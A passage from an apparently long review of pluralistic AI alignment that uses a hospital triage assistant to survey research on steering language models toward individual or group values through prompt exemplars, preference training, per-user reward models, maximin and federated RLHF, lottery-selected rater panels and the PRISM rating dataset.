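If small changes in the target preferences reorder the models, as Kohane reports, a model that suits one doctor might not suit another. But rankings can also change by chance or because some models use exemplars better than others, and both occur in Kohane's data.

For this test he used three groups of patients, each more seriously ill than the last, and his rule was to see patients from the more serious group first. He compared the models' decisions on 20 pairs before and after giving the models 81 exemplars. Then he changed the rule so that anyone with eye pain came first, and repeated the procedure.

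| | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with original rule, before → after | 0.60 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.44 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| ACI, original rule | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Agreement with eye-pain rule, before → after | 0.25 → 0.17 | 0.02 → 0.08 | 0.31 → 0.31 |
| ACI, eye-pain rule | −0.48 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The order by ACI reverses, with GPT-4o going from first to last and Gemini from last to first. The order by agreement is the same in all four conditions, whichever rule the hospital preferred, with Claude first, GPT-4o second and Gemini third. Because the ACI measures change, Claude scored zero on the original rule despite agreeing with it perfectly, while GPT-4o scored higher despite still making mistakes. The reversal therefore reflects how the models responded to exemplars, and it gives no reason to think that the best-fitting model depends on the target.

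Chance could also account for part of the reversal. With 20 pairs, a single decision changes kappa by roughly 0.1. GPT-4o's drop from 0.25 to 0.17 under the eye-pain rule amounts to two or three of the 60 decisions in its three runs, and Gemini's rise amounts to about two. The runs without exemplars don't use the target rule, so a model's consistency in those runs should be about the same under both rules, but GPT-4o's was 0.60 the first time and 0.80 the second. If the patient pairs were the same, that difference is noise. Swapping the two values would shrink GPT-4o's scores to about 0.11 and −0.28, but the order would still be reversed. Kohane warns against using his results to rank the models for triage.

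The kidney study offers cleaner evidence that models differ in their ability to use exemplars, because the models predict the same remaining 20 choices for each person whether or not the prompt contains the first 20. With exemplars, Gemini 2.5 Pro rises from fifth place to first, while GPT-4o drops from second to sixth and DeepSeek-V3 from third to seventh. Sampling error is around one or two points, with up to 2,640 predictions per model, so the changes of more than five points are probably not due to chance, though those of about one point could easily be.

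Small changes to a prompt can also alter a model's answers without any change in values. In a separate set of 14 kidney scenarios, the same researchers swapped the order of the two patients, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in five. When they asked the questions in a different order, Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference changed in six. GPT-4o changed one answer under each modification, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed none. Nearly all the changes involved patients who differed in their number of dependents. The models also disagreed most with each other in those scenarios.

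Repeated runs of one model can't substitute for a group of people, either. Across those 14 scenarios, 17.3 per cent of human answers differed from the majority choice. For the language models, which each answered every scenario 60 times, the figure was between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent. A triage assistant run 60 times would mostly give the same answer, with some variation due to wording.

Swapping exemplars between people is one way to separate the explanations. A researcher would give a model Ana's exemplars and score it against both Ana's and Bob's remaining choices, then do the same with Bob's exemplars. If Ana's exemplars convey her values, the model should match her choices better with her exemplars than with Bob's. If both sets help equally, the model has probably learned the format of the task, or some judgement that Ana and Bob share. Scoring the model against everyone else's choices as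 well would show how far one person's exemplars serve a group. The kidney study only compared prompting with exemplars to prompting without them, but its data from 132 people would be enough for such a swap.

### From one clinician to a panel

Kohane calls for future work to use decisions from many people, including patients, and his later research moves in that direction. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes an international effort to record how people make triage decisions and how they think those decisions should be made. According to Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, the project aims to compare models with decisions from places such as the Indian countryside and Chinese and American cities, and to find out whether developers can adjust models to local values. Kohane also led a proposal, summarised in the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are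 Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, to label clinical AI tools with the values they prioritise.

The group's experiments have so far measured the values that models already display, and have not tested exemplars from several doctors or exemplars chosen to reduce inequality. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to compare blood-sugar summaries from simulated diabetes patients, and checked the resulting rankings against two clinical measures. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models with 25 physicians in the United States on 50 ethical dilemmas.

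Each dilemma in the second study has two medically reasonable options that favour different values. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, which protects the patient but overrides their wishes. The researchers label how each option affects four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. An option scores +1 on a value it promotes, −1 on one it violates and 0 otherwise. For each value v, they subtract the second option's score from the first's to get a difference Δᵥ. They then estimate a weight wᵥ for each value from the formula

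log-odds of choosing the first option = sum of wᵥ × Δᵥ over the four values

If the first option promotes autonomy and the second violates it, Δ is 2 for autonomy. With a weight of 0.4 on autonomy and no other values at stake, the decision-maker would choose the first option about 69 per cent of the time. A final step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

Autonomy's share was 43.7 per cent for the physicians as a group, but between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent for four models: GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. These four were further from the group's profile than 95 per cent of individual physicians. The other eight models fell within the physicians' range. Chandak and colleagues compare most of the models to an opinionated physician, which makes a hospital's choice of model rather like appointing a dictator in Arrow's sense, one person whose preferences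 decide for the whole group, without first finding out those preferences.

The comparison is limited, because patients can ask a different physician for a second opinion, whereas a single model's answers varied very little. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option had the support of more than 70 per cent of physicians, but 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas. A model's answers also varied no more on dilemmas that divided the physicians than on the others. In most of their written explanations, the models discussed values on both sides before choosing one option. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the models' explanations were fairly close to Overton pluralism, but their decisions were far from distributional pluralism.

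These models were much steadier than those in Kohane's 2024 study. When the researchers reworded the ethically important sentences in a dilemma, three models changed their decision less than 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the wording stayed the same. Reversing the ethical content of those sentences raised the figure to 23 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that the models respond to values rather than phrasing. But more than three quarters of decisions stayed the same after the reversal, so some of the steadiness may be insensitivity to ethical content, which would be a poor sign for steering models with exemplars.

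The value labels also affected the results. When other physicians relabelled the dilemmas, the order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed largely the same, with about seven of the 66 pairs of models switching order. Only two of the 12 models kept the same full ranking of the four values. The finding that GPT 5.2 was far from this panel is therefore more certain than its exact ranking of the four values.

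The study also shows that one person's values can be hard to learn from their decisions. After 50 decisions per physician, the researchers could establish for only 11 of the 25 that the physician gave the four values unequal weight. Some of the other 14 may weigh the values equally, but for the rest 50 decisions were too few. Kidney choices involve fewer considerations, which may be why the small network learned so much from 20 of them. A hospital that wants to copy a doctor's judgement on ethical dilemmas may need far more exemplars than the doctor has time to provide.

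Chandak and colleagues gave the models no exemplars, and they list steering a model towards a chosen value profile as an open question. They cite other researchers' evidence, which suggests that current models are hard to steer in this way.

### Exemplars that carry more than one person's taste

A prompt can also keep its exemplars separate from the user's preferences. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues propose *few-shot comparative regression*. The prompt contains a few worked examples ("few-shot") that show how to score possible answers on a set of attributes. The model then predicts numerical scores ("regression") for the answers side by side ("comparative"), and the system chooses the answer whose scores best match a target profile for the user.

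In an invented example, answers are scored from 0 to 1 on fairness and care. Answer P scores 0.9 for fairness and 0.3 for care, while answer Q scores 0.4 and 0.8. The system picks P for a user whose target is 0.8 for fairness and 0.4 for care, and Q for a user whose targets are reversed, using the same exemplars and scores for both. Adams and colleagues present this approach as an alternative to RLHF's single reward.

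For the triage assistant, one set of exemplars could then serve every doctor in the hospital, and anyone could inspect the profile in use. The hospital would still have to decide whose profile to adopt. The method also assumes that the listed attributes cover what people care about. If a doctor's decisions depend on how long patients have waited and waiting time isn't on the list, no target profile can reproduce those decisions.

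*ALIGN* (2025) applies a related approach to medical triage. The software uses the prompt to steer a model towards a named attribute, and users can compare the steered model's decisions with an unsteered model's. One attribute is moral desert, the idea that people's past conduct affects what they deserve. Naming the attribute makes explicit a controversial priority that could go unnoticed in a doctor's past cases. The software can also steer a model towards the opinions of a demographic group.

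Other designs use exemplars from whole groups. The usual method retrieves the past cases most similar to the new question. *SPICA* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also selects cases by how the groups' judgements of them differ, so that the prompt contains cases that are informative about the group in question. The researchers collected judgements from 544 people in four demographic groups. Group members rated the resulting answers up to 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale than answers based on similarity alone. The gain was small, but every group benefited, while ordinary retrieval helped only some of them. Using group exemplars still means treating the members of a group as alike, so a person who disagrees with most of their group could end up worse off than with no exemplars.

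Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tried to reproduce a varied population by prompting models with the preferences of many individuals. Their measure was *social value orientation*, the weight people give to someone else's gain when they divide points with that person. They put the orientations of people who had played a bargaining game into the prompts of eight models and asked the models to play the same game. They then combined the results, weighting each orientation by its share of the human players.

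In the game, two players take turns acting on a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, for up to six turns. On each turn, a player can either pass or take 75 per cent of the pot, which ends the game and leaves the rest to the other player. Taking on the first turn gives the taker 30 points and the other player 10. If the first player passes, the second can take 60 and leave 20. If both players pass every time, they get nothing in one version of the game and equal shares in the other.

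The researchers compared the models with the human players on the probability of taking at each turn. Adding the orientations to the prompt reduced the average error from 0.32 to 0.24 in the version that can end with nothing, and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the version that can end with equal shares. The average reduction per model was 25 per cent in the first version and 36 per cent in the second. As one would expect, a more generous orientation generally made a model less likely to take, except on the last turn of the first version, where passing would hurt both players.

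The remaining errors were large. In the first version, a player who tossed a coin at every turn would have matched the humans better than six of the eight models did. In the second version, all but three models beat the coin. GPT-5.4 Mini matched the humans best in that version, with an error of about 0.1, but it had less than a 23 per cent chance of passing a test of whether it understood the rules. A good match to human averages is therefore weak evidence that a model reasoned about the game as the people did.

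One likely reason these prompts helped when the kidney exemplars mostly failed is that social value orientation puts people on a single scale from selfish to generous, so the model only has to connect "more generous" with "takes less often". To predict a kidney respondent's choices, it has to work out how that person weighs age against drinking and dependents. The game study also tested whether the models matched the population's overall behaviour, while the kidney study tested whether they matched each person's own choices. A model can match a population and still be wrong about the people in it, as Wu and Bodhwani's two-group example showed.

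Saponara and colleagues also asked the models to complete the point-dividing task without any orientation in the prompt. The answers depended on the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. The researchers conclude that models can be useful here without stable social preferences of their own, as long as they can turn a description of someone's preferences into matching choices. A triage assistant needs the same ability.

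### Whether prompts serve individuals equally well

Prompting could still work well for some people and badly for others. The value inequity index described in the first section gives a rough estimate of this variation for 2024 models, at about 2 to 3 percentage points. Because the index is based on standard deviations, a value of 3 on a dimension with two groups would mean an accuracy gap of four to six points, depending on the formula. But comparing groups can't detect a person whose values are unusual for every group they belong to.

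Average accuracy also hides such people. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 57.5 per cent on the kidney choices, but it could have predicted some respondents almost perfectly and others worse than chance. This variation matters when choosing a doctor for a model to copy. If exemplars work best for people with common preferences, a model might copy a typical doctor fairly well but respond to an unusual doctor's exemplars with something closer to its default.

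Evidence from a different task suggests that models reproduce common judgements more easily. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) tested how well models reproduce people's judgements about whether a division of resources is fair, and found the closest match where people largely agreed with each other. Newer and more capable models did no better, and GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people less closely than smaller models such as Phi-4-14B. These tests measured the models' own answers, so they don't show whether exemplars would have improved the match.

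The study measures accuracy in two ways, which differ in how they count dissenters. *Modal accuracy* is the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer matches the most common human answer. *Pointwise accuracy* compares the model's answers with those of individual participants. If three of four people find their share acceptable and one doesn't, a model that always answers "acceptable" scores 100 per cent on the first measure and 75 per cent on the second. If the same person dissents on every question, a model that always gives the majority answer still has a modal accuracy of 100 per cent, even though it is wrong about that person every time.

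## Training experiments: whose feedback shapes the model

Examples in a prompt often changed a model's choices very little. Training changes the model's weights, so the people who supply the feedback should have a stronger effect. A hospital that fine-tunes its triage assistant on one doctor's decisions, for example, can expect the assistant to match that doctor more closely than if it had only put those decisions in the prompt. The experiments below vary who gives the feedback, or how the developer combines it, then measure the model's behavior.

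### Feedback from different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot answers to questions about gender and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so some were very offensive. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed at least slightly in 85 per cent of cases.

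Men had 18 per cent lower odds than women of rating an answer toxic. If a woman has a 50 per cent chance of calling an answer toxic, a comparable man has a 45 per cent chance, a difference of only 5 percentage points. Conservatives had 27 per cent higher odds than liberals of finding an answer emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44 per cent higher odds than White participants. If a liberal or White participant has a 50 per cent chance of finding an answer emotionally aware, the chance is 56 per cent for a comparable conservative and 59 per cent for a comparable Black participant.

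The researchers then fine-tuned seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. They used *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimises

loss = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

where s(y) is the log of the answer's probability under the model in training, minus the log of its probability under the original model. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

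GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. The study also varied several technical choices, which made a bigger difference. In each row of the table, the first option produced the less toxic model.

| Choice in training | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
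| Five-point scale or two-point scale | 0.044 |
| All ratings or the most common rating | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO, another training method | 0.139 |

GPT-4o-mini judged answers emotionally aware 4.9 percentage points more often when models were trained on liberals' feedback than on conservatives' feedback, and 4.6 points more often when they were trained on White participants' feedback than on Black participants' feedback.

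These results show that the source of the feedback changes a model's behaviour, but they do not show who benefits, because the participants never rated the finished models. If men find a given answer less toxic than women do, a model trained on men's ratings might suit men well and still get a worse score from GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85 per cent of the time on 50 answers. This gives some support to the scoring, but it does not show how each group would judge the model trained on its own ratings.

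Members of the same group also often disagreed. Within each group, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model trained on women's feedback therefore combines the judgments of women who often disagree, and it could behave quite differently from a model trained on one woman's feedback.

The benefit of using all the ratings seems to come from including every rater's information, though Ali and colleagues credit the disagreement that the full set preserves. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the original models, while averaging the ratings of each answer, which removes the disagreement, reduced it by 0.229. Taking the most common rating reduced it by only 0.158, hardly better than the 0.146 from picking one rater. With three raters and five possible scores, there is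 often no most common rating, and the researchers broke such ties at random. On these results, a hospital with ratings from three doctors might gain more from averaging them than from deciding which doctor to follow.

### One reward model per person

A developer can avoid blending people's preferences by training a separate reward model for each person. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight personalisation methods, mostly built on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. Its three datasets differ greatly in how much room they leave for personalisation.

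| Dataset | "Users" | Pairs of answers with any disagreement | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 invented personas | 100% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models standing in for people | 87% | 33–93% |

The best method trained a single reward model on feedback from all users. The model receives a code for the user along with the answer, and its loss combines a term for that user's preferences with a term for preferences in general. This improved accuracy by up to 6 per cent over training a separate reward model for each user, which was a strong baseline and came second on all three datasets.

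On the Reddit data, the only dataset with real people, nearly all the methods performed about equally well because the majority agreed with each annotator more than 80 per cent of the time. Where users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36 per cent. The worst method, which retrieved three of a user's past choices and put them in the prompt, had an accuracy close to guessing. That fits the kidney experiment, although a 7-billion-parameter model is a weak test of in-context alignment.

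The method with the highest average accuracy was not the best for every user. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority only 33 per cent of the time, so even a perfect model of the majority would have been wrong about this user about two-thirds of the time. For this user, the ordinary pooled reward model failed, the separate model succeeded, and the method with the highest average accuracy only partly succeeded.

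Dong and colleagues also came close to directly testing whether one person's model suits another person. For each new user, they found the existing user with the most similar preferences and applied that user's reward model unchanged. It predicted the new user's choices only marginally better than the ordinary pooled model did. Another method, which had learned how to adapt to new users, did much better. With 30 to 300 of the new user's own choices, it approached the accuracy of a model trained on about 100,000. The users were simulated, and there were so few that the closest match may not have been very close.

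### What personalisation can cost other people

Personalising a reward model also made it worse at safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on both and trained it further on one user's preferences. Its performance in these areas then fell by up to 20 per cent on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. They call this loss the "personalization tax".

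The P-SOUPS personas differ in expertise, informativeness and style, and none includes a preference for less safety. The loss of safety was a side effect of training heavily on other preferences. In the same way, training a triage assistant on a doctor's preference for short notes could make it worse at weighing symptoms.

A user who gets answers in a preferred style benefits from personalisation, but much of the harm may fall on other people. If a developer trained a chatbot with a reward model that had become worse at recognising dangerous answers, the chatbot might help a user do something that harms a neighbour. The neighbour gave no feedback and has no setting to change, and the same is true of a patient in the hospital whose symptoms the assistant misjudges. A higher score for individual alignment wouldn't reveal either problem, because it only measures whether the user got the preferred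 answer.

The 20 per cent figure is not a reliable forecast, because Dong and colleagues measured reward models and didn't train chatbots with them. The large losses also came from the two synthetic datasets, while the model trained on real annotators' preferences lost little. The figure can't be compared with the 6 per cent gain from pooling, since the two come from different tests. It still gives developers good reason to repeat the safety tests for each user after personalising a model.

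### Aiming at the worst-served group

The methods so far make the model fit particular people or an average of them. A developer can also write concern for the worst-off into the training objective. In ordinary RLHF, the developer looks for the policy π, meaning the model's way of choosing answers, that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − c · KL(π, π₀)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average reward for the model's answers y to prompts x, and c · KL(π, π₀) is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. *Maximin RLHF* gives each group g its own reward r_g and maximises

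min over g of E[r_g(x, y)] − c · KL(π, π₀)

so that only an improvement for the group with the lowest average reward counts. As training raises that group's reward, another group may become the worst-served, and the effort shifts to it. A method of this kind, MaxMin-RLHF, came from Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, object that it concentrates each update on a single group and wastes what the others' feedback could contribute. It also requires everyone's data in one place.

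The position of the minimum in the formula matters a good deal, because protecting the worst-off group in each decision can leave every group worse off than protecting the group with the lowest average. Suppose two groups of patients face two equally common decisions. In the first, option P is worth 10 to group A and 0 to group B, and option Q is worth 4 to both. In the second, option R is worth 0 to A and 10 to B, and option S is worth 4 to both. A model that maximizes the lower value in each decision chooses Q and S, and both groups average 4. A model that maximizes the lower of the two groups' averages chooses P and R, and both groups average 5.

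The first version still makes sense when each decision has grave consequences, because one patient's good luck tomorrow doesn't compensate another who dies today. The second is usually better for a long series of small decisions.

### Combining groups that keep their data

Two related studies, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* and its successor *APPA*, use *federated* training, in which each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server. Both take the minimum of the groups' scores separately for each question. In the first study, the groups are countries, and the task is to predict how people in each country answered survey questions. The server combines the countries' scores for each answer by taking the average, the minimum, the maximum or an adaptive mixture.

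The adaptive mixture gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. If h_g is a group's past alignment score, its weight is

α_g = e^((1 − h_g)/0.1) / (sum of the same expression over all groups)

If two groups have past scores of 0.5 and 0.7, the lower-scoring group gets a weight of 0.88 and the other gets 0.12. The server then calculates log(average of e^(α_g r_g)), which behaves much like a weighted average when the weights are small. If the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the server uses a plain average instead.

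On the ranking task described earlier, the first study trained Gemma 2 2B with a reward based on how many options the model put in the right position. By that measure, the results were:

| How the server combined scores | Average country | Worst-served country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive mixture | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
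| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

The adaptive mixture had the highest average and the most even scores. According to the study's text, it also had the best result for the worst-served country, but the study's results table shows that the plain average did. Taking the minimum for each question did worst on all three measures, including the one it was meant to improve. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between single training runs may well be noise, so it is safer to conclude only that this method brought no visible benefit here.

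In many of the other comparisons, the adaptive mixture and the plain average produced almost identical models, probably because the server switched to a plain average whenever the fairness index reached 0.9. For several rewards, the finished models had an index of about 0.99, so the two methods may have been the same for much of the training.

*APPA* raises the threshold to 0.99 and smooths each group's record over time, so that one bad round doesn't change the weights much. Srewa and colleagues tested it on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, using groups of countries and groups of Americans. They report that it improved alignment with the worst-served group by 28 per cent in the best case, compared with averaging, and that in most settings it kept overall alignment higher than taking the minimum did.

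Both studies measure how well the model predicts each group's survey answers, not how the group's members would fare under the model's decisions.

### Drawing the raters by lottery

Maximin RLHF changes how much each group's reward counts. Another approach keeps the same training objective but changes who supplies the feedback. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) use a method for selecting citizens' assemblies. They took 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset of rated chatbot conversations, and set quotas to match US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. An algorithm then designed a lottery over 145-person panels that met the quotas. It made the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

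If Lᵢ is the average DPO loss on rater i's comparisons, training on a single panel S of k people, the *Hard Panel*, minimises

(1/k) × sum of Lᵢ over the people in S

so each member counts equally, however many comparisons they made. The *Soft Panel* keeps all the raters and weights each by the probability πᵢ that the lottery selects them:

(1/k) × sum of πᵢLᵢ over all raters

A rater with a 40 per cent chance of selection counts four times as much as one with a 10 per cent chance. The two objectives are equal on average over all the panels the lottery might draw.

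The researchers trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and tested them against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. At the largest size, answers from the model trained on the Hard Panel's feedback beat those from the model trained on all the raters' feedback 61.8 per cent of the time. The figure for the Soft Panel was 52 per cent, and the model trained on PRISM's own representative US sample came between the two. The order was the same at all three sizes.

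Representativeness alone can't easily explain why one panel did so much better, since both share the same objective on average. Sana and colleagues drew only one Hard Panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The amount of repetition also differed, because every model received the same number of training steps, enough for two passes through the full set of 57,750 comparisons. The Hard Panel model made about 20 passes through its 5,737 comparisons, and the model trained on the US sample made about 12. The ranking of the trained models follows the number of passes. When the researchers shortened training to equalise how far the models' weights moved, the order held and the gaps shrank slightly, which partly addresses this concern. Drawing several panels would address more of it. Until then, the 52 per cent is the better estimate of what representative weighting achieves, and even that includes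 the effect of giving each rater an equal say before the lottery weights apply.

The panel is also less American than a reader would expect from its quotas. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and the others met the demographic targets but were in other countries. A British and an American graduate of the same age and religion may have quite different views on, say, health care.

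A fair lottery protects each person's chance to take part, but DPO then combines the panel members' preferences, so a group with a tenth of the seats has about a tenth of the influence. If its members disagree with the rest of the panel on every question, they can lose every time. Maximin RLHF could instead give that group nearly all the influence for as long as it remained the group the model served worst.

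### Whom to ask

A hospital with a limited budget for feedback has to choose between asking one doctor many questions and asking many people a few. The normal illustration from the theory section gives a simple answer if the goal is average benefit. Suppose the hospital can afford B ratings of each option and divides them equally among n people. If every rating contains an independent random error with variance v, the share of the attainable benefit is

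√(ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n + v/B))

The error term, v/B, is the same however the hospital divides the ratings, but the effect of personal taste, (1 − ρ)/n, shrinks as the number of people (n) grows. Asking one doctor repeatedly therefore gives a clearer measure of that doctor's preferences without making them more typical. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, 100 ratings (B) and an error variance (v) of 4, one doctor giving all the ratings captures 54 per cent. Twenty people giving five ratings each capture 89 per cent, and 100 people giving one each capture 93 per cent.

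Other goals favour a different division. Halpern and colleagues' result on types of preference requires at least two comparisons per person, so it doesn't apply if everyone answers only one question. Maximin RLHF needs a reliable reward for every group, but a representative panel of 145 has only about three members from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population. A hospital that wants to protect such a group should recruit more of its members than their share of the population, then correct for this when it calculates the average.

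It should also record how strongly people feel, because summing welfare requires it. PRISM raters give numerical scores, but Sana and colleagues turned every difference in score, however small, into a simple preference.

### New questions and new measures

A model that matches people's answers to the questions it was trained on may still be wrong about new ones. Srewa and colleagues kept a fifth of their survey questions out of training and tested the models on those. This is a fair test of how the models handle new questions from the same surveys in the same multiple-choice format. But the targets were another model's predictions of what each group would answer, so shared errors could make the results look better than they are. Predicting opinions about Germany's influence in the European Union is also very different from deciding which patient a doctor sees first.

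Results from the earlier federated study show that such training may not carry over reliably even to a closely related task. Some of the models learned to put survey options in each country's order of preference, and the researchers also tested how well these models predicted the proportion of people who chose each option. The results depended on the measure. By cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the baseline without this training. By Wasserstein distance, where lower is better, they improved from 0.10 to about 0.07.

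None of these experiments involved training a language model on one real person's choices and then asking other people how its decisions affect them. Most used feedback from groups, and the study with a separate reward model for each user had only five human annotators. The language models had at most 14 billion parameters, and in Sana and colleagues' tests the effect of the panels grew with model size, so larger models might respond more strongly to whoever supplies the feedback. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap at the scale of these studies. A researcher could train one model on each doctor's choices, have every doctor and a sample of patients rate all the models' decisions, and compare each doctor's rating of the model trained on their choices with everyone else's ratings of it.

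## Rating data: who chooses the model and who has to live with it

The most direct test of whether one doctor's model suits other people would be to train it and ask them. An easier approximation is to let a few people pick their favourite from a set of existing models, then look up how everyone else rated that model. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, on the ratings that Sana and colleagues later used for training.

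### How PRISM gathered its ratings

In November and December 2023, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the census in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of these, 1,396 then talked with language models. The researchers asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a subject that divides people in their community or country.

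Up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answered each opening message. The person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. The experiment uses only the ratings of the opening answers, because those compare different models.

The researchers selected the models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, in October 2023 and told them to keep their answers to about 50 words. The scores of individual models are now out of date, but the relation between the people who chose a model and the people who got it is still of interest.

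### Seven panels in the seat of power

Kirk and colleagues had seven kinds of panel each choose the model its members rated highest on average. Four kinds were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a representative national sample. The other three each contained 100 people from a single group: men, White people, or people aged 45 and over.

The researchers then imposed that model on four populations, which were everyone in the national sample, everyone except men, everyone except White people, and everyone under 45. They measured welfare by *mean rating*, the average score that members of the population gave the model, and *mean choice*, how often members rated it highest when it was on offer. They drew many panels of each kind to get a distribution of welfare for that kind, which shows how often such a panel chooses badly.

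Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model with lower average welfare. Panels drawn from a single group tended to choose models that served people outside the group less well. In the US, for instance, models chosen by 100 people from the whole sample gave the population a better distribution of outcomes than models chosen by 100 men. Results were similar in the UK, and when the researchers estimated ratings for models that a person had never seen.

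The panels of 100 White people appeared to serve the US population as a whole better than representative panels of the same size, but they left people who were not White worse off. Kirk and colleagues don't explain why these panels did better overall. One possibility is that, because most people in a census-matched US sample are White, a panel of White people gives a slightly biased but less noisy estimate of the overall average. A hospital that compared the two panels on average welfare alone would choose the all-White one, even though it leaves patients who are not White worse off.

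These comparisons show which kind of panel did better but give little indication of how much better. They may also overstate how well large panels did. Panel members came from the same group whose ratings were used to measure welfare, so a chance run of high ratings could both win a model the vote and raise its measured welfare. This overlap is considerable with 100 panel members. Using different people's ratings to choose the model and to measure welfare would remove it.

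The best model on the choice measure reached only 45 per cent in the US sample, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect a single model to satisfy everyone. That is plausible, but the figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks. People usually saw four answers, so a model picked at random would win about 25 per cent of the time. A model could also score 45 per cent even if everybody had identical tastes, as long as it gave the best answer to 45 per cent of questions.

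### From ten people to one

The smallest panel had ten members, so the experiment didn't test a single person choosing the model. The trend from 100 members to 10 suggests that one person would do worse still, but PRISM's data can't show how much worse, because the average participant rated only about 20 opening answers from 14 of the 21 models. A single person's ratings would therefore leave out about a third of the models and cover most of the others with only one or two answers each.

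The trend therefore reflects both this shortage of evidence and the difference in tastes discussed in the theory section. A doctor who had used every model for a month might choose much better than the trend implies, and the hospital can also pick its doctor carefully rather than at random.

### Topic, noise or values

The panels may have disagreed for reasons unrelated to values. People chose their own topics, so men and women may have preferred different models because they asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues say the experiment can't separate the effect of topics from the effect of values.

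Which model did well clearly depended on the topic. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. People's backgrounds also had some influence on what they asked. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people talked more about elections and travel. After allowing for the type of conversation, 11 per cent of the estimated links between identity and topic were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1 per cent. But there was a large overlap in what people of different backgrounds asked. When the researchers clustered nearly identical opening messages, 84 per cent of the clusters were at least as demographically mixed as expected for a random sample of the same size.

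Sampling noise accounts for some of the more striking differences. Llama-7b fell seven places in the ranking when only people born in Asia were counted, and Mistral-7b rose seven places among people born in Africa. PRISM has 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa. Even random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset did not settle the order of the top ten models, so shifts of this size are weak evidence of Asian or African preferences.

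A cleaner test compares ratings of identical conversations. In 40 cases, two or more people sent the same message and received the same answer, and the gap between the highest and lowest rating averaged 35.4 points. In 44 other cases, one person rated the same answer more than once, usually because two related models had produced identical text, and the gap averaged 5.8 points.

The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement between people could come from individuals rating inconsistently. The average squared gap is about 2,260 between different people's ratings and 120 between one person's ratings of identical texts, or about 5 per cent as large. This probably understates the noise, because the repeated answers nearly always appeared together on one screen, where people could see that the texts matched and rate them accordingly. The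 comparison doesn't measure how much a person's rating would change from one day to the next.

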